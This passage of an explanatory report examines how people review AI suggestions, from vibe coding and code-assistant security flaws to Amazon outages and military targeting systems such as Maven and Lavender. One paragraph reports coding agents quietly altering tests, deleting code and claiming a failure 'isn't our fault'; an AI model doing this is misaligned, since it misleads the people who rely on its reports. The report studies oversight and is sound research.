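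In Qiao and colleagues' screen recordings, students with higher comprehension scores went back an average of 10.8 times to look at code after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring ones. Among the agent users in the tic-tac-toe study, the seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt answered 62%. Even those who accepted changes file by file scored below the average of the chatbot group, which had written most of its own code.

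Careful checking may improve understanding, but understanding the code may also make it easier to check. The students who reviewed file by file had scored higher on a web programming test before they began. Balepur and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for those scores, but they call the analysis exploratory because the groups were small.

Averages can hide such differences between people. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, had 21 students add user registration to an online shop with more than 240 files of code. Only some could use ChatGPT. All then added a login function without AI or web searches. After each task, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about the code. On average, the two groups showed no major difference in comprehension.

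Alakmeh and colleagues then sorted the 21 students by how they worked. "Self-sufficient" developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers worked out what they wanted to do but relied on AI to do it. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI, understood little of the result and struggled when they had to work without AI. These types come from this one group and still need testing on others. They offer one explanation for why a comparison of averages can find little or no harm even when some developers cannot explain the code they submitted.

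## Why do developers often look closely only after something fails?

Checking generated code takes time now, while any benefit usually comes later. If a program runs without errors, a developer may conclude that there is little to find. A failure proves that something is wrong and often shows where. But many mistakes never cause a visible failure, so developers who wait for one will miss them and may come to think the tool is more accurate than it is.

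### Running the code first

*Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) quotes the February 2025 post in which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced the term. Karpathy wrote, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore", and said that he pasted error messages back to the model without comment and that this usually fixed the problem.

At the online shop, a developer working this way would ask the model for the discount fix, run the program and enter the same discount code twice. If the shop refuses the second attempt, the developer moves on. If the page crashes, they copy the error message into the chat and run the new version. They read the code only after the model has failed several times.

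Pasting an error message back into the model is often sensible, since it takes seconds and reading unfamiliar code takes much longer. But a repair can remove an error message without fixing its cause. Suppose the page crashes because the program cannot record that a customer has used the discount. The model could make the program ignore the failed record. The page would then load normally, but customers could reuse the discount without limit.

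Many accounts of vibe coding describe this routine. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources published up to September 2026. Of the 172 that described how people work, 98 mentioned a loop of feeding errors or logs back into the next prompt. Of the 96 that described how sessions unfold, 49 reported repeated rounds of prompting and patching that never reached a solution. These are counts of sources, so they do not show how many developers work this way or how often they get stuck.

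The absence of an error is even weaker evidence that code works when the agent can change the tests. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury et al., 2025) draws on 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviews with 11 people who had tried vibe coding. Some reported that a model had quietly altered tests or deleted code. One interviewee said an agent reported that every test had passed except one that "isn't our fault", although the tests had worked before the agent began.

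A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In one video that Sarkar and Drosos watched, a developer building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates. The developer wanted a range of dates but didn't say so, and accepted a tool from the model that looked up a single date. Later, the developer explicitly asked for a range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched only one date. The developer blamed the earlier choice.

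### How much checking people do

In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources before surveying 162 vibe coders. In those sources, they found 132 descriptions of how people checked generated code, or failed to, and sorted them into seven categories.

| What the description showed | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
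| Skipped checks | 48 | 36% |
| Manual testing or editing | 38 | 29% |
| Uncritical trust | 24 | 18% |
| Asking the AI to check its own work | 13 | 10% |
| Prompting again instead of debugging | 6 | 5% |
| Running the code to see if it works | 2 | 2% |
| Confusion about how to check | 1 | 1% |

Only eight descriptions fall under prompting again or running the code to see if it works, but that count probably understates how often the sources described these habits. Fawzy and colleagues also used the label "skipped checks" for people who considered code good enough if it ran, and under that label they discuss experienced developers who pasted error messages back to the model.

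The percentages are shares of descriptions, not of developers. One article could supply several descriptions, and some were comments about other people, such as a remark that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically. Fawzy and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the 29% as experienced developers who reported adjusting the code or adding tests.

The selection also made careless behaviour look more common. Fawzy and colleagues were looking for accounts of vibe coding, so they excluded experienced developers who reviewed the code critically without skipping any checks. Even so, more than a quarter of the remaining descriptions involved manual testing or editing.

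Sarkar and Drosos found more checking when they analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which four programmers explained what they were doing as they vibe coded. All four reviewed the generated code often, but lightly. They skimmed the highlighted changes, looked for familiar names and function calls, and stopped when something caught their eye. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds because they looked like what the programmer wanted.

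A quick scan can catch many errors. The same programmer often rejected code that used nonexistent functions. But a scan is less likely to reveal that a program marks a discount as used too early or too late, since every line may look familiar and only the order is wrong.

Errors often prompted the programmers to work by hand. One began investigating almost as soon as an error appeared, using the browser's diagnostic tools and testing guesses about the cause. Another looked into an error in newly generated code and found that it had exposed an older bug elsewhere. But a third refused to fix an error by hand, citing Karpathy's description of vibe coding.

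These four people may not be typical, since they were all skilled programmers performing for an audience on YouTube or Twitch. An audience might make a programmer more careful, but it can also make them less careful. One of the four said, "I could test this API, but let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving.

Other sources also describe more checking than Karpathy did. Siddeeq and colleagues found that 82 of the 172 sources on working methods mentioned checks such as automated tests or inspecting the program as it ran. Of 151 sources on what goes wrong, 31 mentioned minimal review. It seems that many vibe coders check something, but often only by running the program or glancing at the changes.

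One reason developers keep review short is that reading code can spoil what they enjoy about vibe coding. Pimenova and colleagues found that many vibe coders seek flow, a state of deep and effortless absorption, and that reviewing large amounts of code interrupts it. One Reddit user reported ending the day more mentally exhausted because of "constant code review mode". Some instead ask a model to audit the code, which preserves the flow but relies on the model to detect mistakes that it or a similar model made.

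One interviewee, however, said that reading the code line by line and testing it were the two best tools for vibe coding well. People also used vibe coding freely for weekend projects and personal tools, but were more cautious when the stakes were higher, as with passwords, sensitive data and safety-critical systems.

### When a check seems worth the time

A simple rule can explain much of this behaviour. A developer should inspect a suggestion when

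chance of an error × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking.

Developers do not know the true chance of an error, so they must estimate it, mostly from errors they have noticed.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, but a developer notices only one error in five. After accepting 100 suggestions, the developer has accepted five errors and noticed one, so they would estimate an error rate of 1% from experience. Suppose also that an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes on average, and that checking a suggestion takes 10 minutes.

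| | Error rate | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Perceived rate | 1% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |

Checking breaks even at an error rate of 10/600, or about 1.7%. The developer's estimate is below that, but the true rate is three times the break-even rate. A diligent, careful developer could therefore follow the rule and still skip checks that would save an average of 20 minutes each.

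The example also shows why a failure can abruptly change a developer's behaviour. A second visible error among the 100 suggestions would have raised the estimate to 2% and the expected loss to 12 minutes, enough to justify checking every suggestion. If the next 150 suggestions then caused no visible trouble, the estimate would fall to 0.8% and the expected loss to less than 5 minutes. The developer would stop checking again, even though the assistant had been equally unreliable throughout.

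Developers have even more reason to read code that has just failed, because the chance that it contains an error is close to 100%. But trying another prompt may be quicker. If a new prompt takes two minutes and works half the time, and reading the code takes ten minutes, a developer who tries the prompt first and reads only if it fails will spend seven minutes on average. This is a good reason to paste the error message back once, but it becomes weaker with each failed attempt, since the failures suggest that the model is unlikely to fix the problem.

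The figures in the table hold only if a check finds every error. A check that finds only some errors saves less, and a ten-minute check that catches fewer than one in three is not worthwhile even at the true error rate. The participants who searched generated code for planted faults found 80% of them, but they knew the faults were there.

The example also assumes that an error does as much harm when nobody notices it at first as when someone catches it immediately. If hidden errors never did any harm, the average loss per error would be 120 minutes, and the expected loss per suggestion would be 6 minutes even at the true error rate. The developer would then be right not to check. That may well be the case for a script that someone runs once and deletes. But a hidden error may do the shop no harm for a year and then a great deal.

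Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not bear the whole loss. If the developer would spend 60 of the 600 minutes on repairs and other people would bear the rest, the developer's own expected loss would be only 3 minutes at the true error rate. Even if that developer knew exactly how often the assistant is wrong, they would have too little reason to check unless they also cared about the loss to others.

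### Steady performance and attention

People may also stop noticing errors that are in plain view. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's accuracy stayed either high or low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

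After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had steady accuracy were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it missed than those whose system's accuracy varied. Steady accuracy seems to have let people turn their attention elsewhere, while changes in accuracy gave them a reason to keep watching. The steady group included people whose system missed many malfunctions, so consistent performance may reduce vigilance even when the system is not especially good.

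In a version of the experiment where monitoring was the only task, participants noticed the misses efficiently whether or not the system's accuracy varied. The effect therefore depended on participants having other tasks. Developers usually have other tasks too, and one attraction of a coding agent is that they can work on something else while it runs.

Watching for malfunctions in a simulator is much simpler than judging code, so the effect may be larger or smaller for developers. But the effect is consistent with Anthropic's permission experiment, in which testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on.

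Sarkar and Drosos suggest that dramatic successes can also greatly increase trust. One programmer in the videos doubted that a model could produce a complicated animation ("It would feel a little bonkers if this actually works") and was delighted when it did. But an assistant that animates a diagram well may still handle payments badly. If a developer starts with easy tasks and gradually moves on to harder ones, the early record will overstate how well the assistant does later.

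### Security flaws

Security flaws are the clearest example of errors that stay hidden. Suppose the shop's program looks up discount codes by inserting whatever the customer types into a database command. This works with real discount codes, so a developer who tests the page only with those will never see an error. But an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command, and use it to read other customers' details.

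One Reddit user quoted by Pimenova and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for a simple application and found that the application stored passwords in plain text. Users could still log in normally, so only someone who looked at the code or the stored data would have noticed the flaw.

Fawzy and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of 1,689 programs produced by GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used code assistants, contained vulnerabilities. That figure describes the tool's output before anyone had a chance to reject it.

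In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Some participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and others did not. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

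Codex is now long out of date, and later models write much better code, but that code is not necessarily secure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 tasks from real open-source projects. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet model, produced working solutions to 61% of the tasks, but solutions that were both working and secure to only 10.5%. Roughly five out of six working solutions therefore had a security flaw that a test of the requested feature would not reveal.

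The experiment shows that an agent can be fairly good at making features work and still be poor at making them safe, which makes running the code a misleading test of its safety. Because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where human programmers had previously introduced vulnerabilities, the results do not show how often generated code is insecure in ordinary work, or that the agent was worse than people. Newer models may also do better.

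Automatic security checks help only in part. In their 2026 review, Siddeeq and colleagues found 22 evaluations of testing and validation tools. Seven reported a benefit, seven reported mixed results, four reported a failure or limitation, and four stated no separate result. Of the four that reported a failure or limitation, one found that code passed its functional tests but still had security problems, and another found that relying on a single scanner gave a misleading picture of how secure the software was.

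Hidden flaws can make even large losses look unimportant under the inspection rule. Suppose a security flaw wastes 6,000 minutes, ten times as much as the error in the earlier example, but only one flaw in 50 becomes visible. If 5% of suggestions contain a flaw, the true expected loss is 300 minutes per suggestion. A developer judging from experience would estimate a flaw rate of 0.1% and an expected loss of 6 minutes, so a ten-minute check still would not seem worthwhile.

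### Amazon's response to outages

Organisations can also tighten their checks after visible failures. Amazon did so in 2026, although the company and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the failures.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week around the beginning of March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and their account information. The Financial Times reported that an internal document for a meeting about the incidents had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of failures going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

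Roytburg also describes a note to staff, obtained by CNBC, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping service.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to its own systems, which let one team's mistake affect more than it should have, and says the cause was "unrelated to AI".

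Even on Amazon's account, the engineer acted on a wrong machine recommendation, which is a commission error. The company may still be right that better safeguards would have contained the damage, since the advice could have led to the mistake and the weak safeguards could have turned it into an outage.

Reports of Amazon's response also conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

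Amazon's denial concerns new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, so it may be consistent with a rule requiring two reviews of every change to these systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The inspection rule also supports focusing on the systems whose failure would do the most harm, since a larger loss justifies more checking.

Amazon has confirmed that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a service disruption in December 2025. The Financial Times had reported that the company's AI coding tools caused at least two AWS outages. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region, but blamed a user's mistake in setting access controls rather than the AI tool. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It says it added the review requirement to learn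 from the event, not because the impact was large.

The AWS case is good evidence that a company added a human check after an incident involving an AI tool. It is weaker evidence about code review, because the new check controls who can act on live systems. The reset on Amazon's retail side would be a closer match to code review, but the details come from leaked documents, and Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the earlier outages.

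Routine changes also cause outages with no known link to AI. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two from November 2026. Microsoft's online office services failed for about a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. In both cases, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not detect or contain. If a company adopts a code assistant and then blames AI for every failure, it may tighten its review of generated code but leave other changes with the same weak safeguards.

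## How are machine suggestions reviewed in military targeting?

Armed forces that use AI to find targets say that a person checks each suggestion and that a commander decides whether to attack. Some reviewers have described their checks as quick and shallow. The best-documented systems are the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender, but most public information about their reviewers comes from interviews, many of them anonymous.

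### The parts of the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir later built the project's software platform, the Maven Smart System. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field, such as space) had licences for it, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

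The platform starts with data feeds, which include drone video, satellite and radar images, and intercepted signals. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the command responsible for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024.

Software then combines the feeds on one map, a step called data fusion. An analyst looking at the truck beside the farmhouse could see the drone video next to a radio signal intercepted at the same spot. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

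Data fusion should make checking easier, because the evidence is already on the screen, but it can also spread an old mistake faster. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after working from a map that did not show the embassy's new address. Someone had doubts and tried to telephone, but could not reach anyone in time. Discussing the case in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), points out that a connected system could make such a doubt easier to raise, or carry the wrong address through to a strike with fewer pauses.

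Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, suggest targets by searching the video and satellite feeds and putting a yellow box around anything they label as a potential target. A person validates the label on the same screen. The user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. In a demonstration described by ABC17 News, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, moved detected targets into a "workflow" for leaders to consider.

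Accepting a label is therefore a much smaller decision than approving a strike. Even if an analyst correctly confirms that the yellow box contains a truck, someone must still establish whose truck it is.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of a vehicle was correct. If the survivor's account is true, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and validating the detection could not have caught that mistake.

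Maven has also changed how many people handle a target before the final decision. The 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that developed the system for targeting, used to have people at six points: choosing an approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, communicating the decision, firing, and reporting the result. Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that computers were replacing people at three of these points and that a person only supervised at a fourth. Only the decision to act and the action itself remained fully human.

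This comes from Manson's reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the arrangement may have changed. But it suggests a weakness in the promise that a human makes the final decision. If software has done the assessments that people used to do, the person who decides may also be the first person to look closely at the evidence.

### What the language models do

Palantir later connected Maven to large language models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, users can ask questions about documents they upload and set up assistants that draw on military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

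Accounts differ on whether the models recommend targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist as saying that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps the other parts of Maven work together. The same article quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" in the 2026 war with Iran. These claims may be compatible, since the Post was writing about AI tools in general, and Maven's computer-vision models do pick out potential targets. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the language models are not finding targets in images but are speeding up the steps that lead to a decision.

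In MIT Technology Review's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026), a defence official said staff might give a chatbot a list of possible targets, ask it to analyse them and rank which to strike first, and then vet its answer. The official did not confirm that the military had used chatbots this way.

A ranking is a recommendation even if the chatbot adds no targets. If a commander has a hundred possible targets and enough aircraft for ten, the ranking determines which ten the commander considers first.

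MIT Technology Review adds that a chatbot's output is easier to access than Maven's map display but harder to verify. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the truck inside it. To check a chatbot's ranking of the truck above a fuel depot, an officer would need to compare the intelligence on both, which is much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save. The chatbot could explain its ranking, but the officer would have to check the explanation too.

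There is firmer evidence that language models have been part of the targeting process in a real war. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief submitted a sworn declaration about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI chief said that a government version had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. But contributing to a workflow could mean anything from ranking the targets to formatting the orders, so the declaration does not show what reviewers had to check.

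### Speed and scale

The best-known figure on Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

The corps achieved this in exercises that range from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour, but it does not show that 20 people check targets as carefully as 2,000 did. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* applies the figure of 20 to the war in Iran, which began long after Probasco's study.

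Probasco also reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making all these decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This time might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank in an empty field, but probably not to find out who has been living in a house.

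Another widely repeated figure comes from an official who spoke to Manson. The Verge reports that the technology took the United States from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised the number to as many as 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) also reports the rise from 1,000 to 5,000, but as the number of targets the system could process. That description fits the war in Iran better, because the United States struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day there.

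| Period of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | about 600 |
| First month | about 11,000 | about 350 |

Manson gave Bateman the totals for the first day and the first ten days. The monthly total comes from the Trump administration, as reported in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Manson cautions that AI was not the only reason for the pace of the strikes.

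These averages do not measure how long anyone spent checking a particular target. Military planners list possible targets before a war, so an officer may already have spent a week studying a building that an aircraft hit in the first hour. The officer would have spent much less time on a truck that appeared that morning.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US operation, wrote that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Reviewers could have more time to think if AI only shortens the search for files, but they have less if it also cuts the time spent questioning the evidence. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for speed and staffing.

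### How often the detections are right

Tech Brew reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. These figures are out of date because computer vision has since improved a great deal, and current models may well do better than analysts. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that advanced AI can search large datasets faster, "and often more accurately", than any analyst alone. His statement is much less precise than the test results, and no newer public figure seems to have replaced the 60%.

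A Pentagon memo from March 2026, reported by Bloomberg (2026), said that making Maven a formal programme would allow rigorous evaluation standards and clear lines of accountability for its performance.

A single score would still be hard to interpret, because accuracy depends on the setting. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models had been trained on images of deserts and could not recognise tanks in snow. The Americans collected new satellite images and retrained the models.

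Accuracy also depends on what the model has to distinguish. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the early suppliers, found detailed categories too difficult and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. A model that labels every human figure "person" could be right every time without helping to distinguish a fighter from a child.

The 2024 figures show how much could depend on the reviewer. If Maven labels 100 objects and gets 60 right, a reviewer who accepts everything lets all 40 mistakes through. A reviewer who judged each label independently, and was right 84% of the time, would let about six mistakes through but would also reject about ten correct labels. In practice a reviewer would probably do worse, because the label is already on the screen and may influence what they see.

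### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later changed his mind. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, though he could see little about why the machine had flagged them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes its description of an officer agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

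This is a clear report of acceptance without understanding, from someone who had used the system and overcome his early doubts about it. It is much weaker evidence of over-acceptance, because an expert could have accepted the yellow boxes quickly and been right if nearly all of them contained Russian tanks. Other people may also have examined the same targets before anyone fired. One targeter's recollection also cannot show how common the habit is.

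His change of mind could have been reasonable too. A user who distrusts a poor model and starts to trust it once it improves is moving towards calibrated reliance. But the successes that win people over may not show that the model is accurate in the way a reviewer needs.

Kraus gives an example from Somalia, where special operators found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it. Opinions began to change after a live raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This showed only that the model could find things people overlooked, and more than half of its detections were still wrong at the time. The raid may have given soldiers good reason to keep the software running, but not to assume its next detection was correct.

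Military ethicists told Manson that people may come to trust the targets on the screen without fully understanding the data behind them. Defenders of Maven reply that its data are better labelled than ever before, so users can trace a suggestion to its sources and headquarters can see what units are doing. This is an advantage over printouts and telephone calls, but being able to trace a suggestion doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer clicks "accept" without opening the record.

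The Pentagon may not know how often that happens. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the urgency of the rollout was the reason. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

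### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations of careless review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reported that an Israeli system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The article was a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call and drew on unnamed intelligence sources.

Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. The sources said that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man.

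If so, the check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it was almost useless for finding wrongly marked men. A male teacher or taxi driver would pass however attentive the reviewer was.

The sources also said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts. If this means that 90% of the marked people were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that a 10% error rate would mean thousands of misidentified civilians. Neither figure estimates how many people were killed because they were wrongly listed.

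Fortune's account attributes the short checks to the great length of the list and the low importance of most people on it. The length alone is not a convincing excuse. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Fifty analysts working 40 hours a week could spend ten minutes on every name and finish in just over three weeks. Ten minutes might still be too little, and the army may not have had 50 analysts to spare, but the calculation suggests that the short checks also reflected a decision about how much effort the names deserved.

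The Israeli military, the IDF, disputes this account. IDF (2024) sets out its position in a statement that it last updated in October 2026.

| | Unnamed sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks people as suspected militants | A database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| What the reviewer does | Often confirms only that the target is a man | Identifies the target under set procedures and cannot rely on the database alone |
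| Who else approves | Officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists | An intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides on the strike |

The statement calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to attack targets in breach of international law. But the sources mainly complained that people approved the machine's choices too easily, which could happen without autonomous selection. The statement also mostly describes what the rules require. A rule that analysts must examine the evidence does not contradict testimony that some did not, just as a software company may require code review and still have developers who approve changes at a glance.

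Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts agree that the machine examined the data first, but differ on how much analysis and vetting followed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than accuracy.

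The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests physical objects rather than people as targets. The Israeli military says it first used the system in an operation in 2021. It also says that an analyst must examine each suggestion thoroughly and an intelligence officer must approve it. Tech Brew reports a former Israeli chief of staff's claim that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

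### The choice of a cut-off

The commanders who decide which suggestions reach reviewers may matter more than the reviewers do. When a system scores people from 1 to 100, someone has to choose the score at which a person is identified as a target.

Suppose that 98% of the 1,000 highest-scoring people are militants, but only 80% of the next 1,000 are. If a commander accepts only the first 1,000, reviewers receive 20 wrong names. Lowering the cut-off to include the next 1,000 raises that to 220. If reviewers catch 20% of wrong names, they miss 16 with the higher cut-off and 176 with the lower one. Doubling their catch rate to 40% would reduce the 176 to 132, while restoring the higher cut-off would reduce it to 16.

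These numbers are invented, and the cut-offs that Israeli commanders used are not public, so it is plausible but unproven that their choices mattered more than the reviewers' trust in the machine. On a related choice, Steven Feldstein, who studies the use of AI in war, told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the Israeli military appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties. That threshold concerns how many bystanders an attack may kill, not how certain the military must be about the target's identity.

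In *Rules of engagement*, Cullen (2026) argues in general terms that the settings of AI-supported weapons result from choices by the people who design and use them. If commanders knowingly accept a 10% error rate, a reviewer who approves the wrong names may be following that policy rather than trusting the machine too much.

### Records that could show what reviewers do

Public evidence does not show what share of wrong machine suggestions either country's reviewers catch. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight of the AI functions used in Iran "remains unclear", including in the attack that hit a school in Minab.

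Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether it vets targets adequately. The US military could probably work out some of this already. If Maven tags its data and lets headquarters follow what users do, as its defenders say, the system may also hold records of how often reviewers click "accept" and how quickly.

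Measuring a catch rate would take more work, because someone would have to establish which suggestions were wrong. Investigating only the strikes that caused an outcry would miss mistakes that nobody reported and mistakes that reviewers stopped. But the military could plant false targets in its exercises and count how many the reviewers reject, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands to test the people approving its coding agent's actions. The 18th Airborne Corps already runs exercises in which it knows what the practice targets are.

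## Do military personnel over-accept AI advice in experiments?

Military personnel accept some wrong AI advice in experiments, but the results are less alarming than accounts of rubber-stamping in Gaza. When an AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft, West Point cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians. Australian trainee officers paid little attention to AI labels, and Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from a machine than when it came from a human officer. However, the experiments were short, and the Israeli one may not have included any wrong recommendations.

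### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected reliance on AI to depend on how much people knew about it. People who know nothing about AI may be suspicious of it, those who know a little may feel they understand it and rely on it too much, and those who know more should know where it tends to fail. This would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

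Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and part of the picture was obscured.

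In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and then chose whether to change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers randomized whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for this task or that its testing and training were still under way.

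As predicted, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background over-relied on it most, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. Reliance also varied with task difficulty, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

The people at the top of this scale were not necessarily experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and the scale gave more weight to whether people had heard about AI or used it than to what they knew. The results give armed forces a reason to worry that a short introductory course could replace suspicion with overconfidence, but the study compared different people at one point in time and did not test any course.

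### Cadets and civilians

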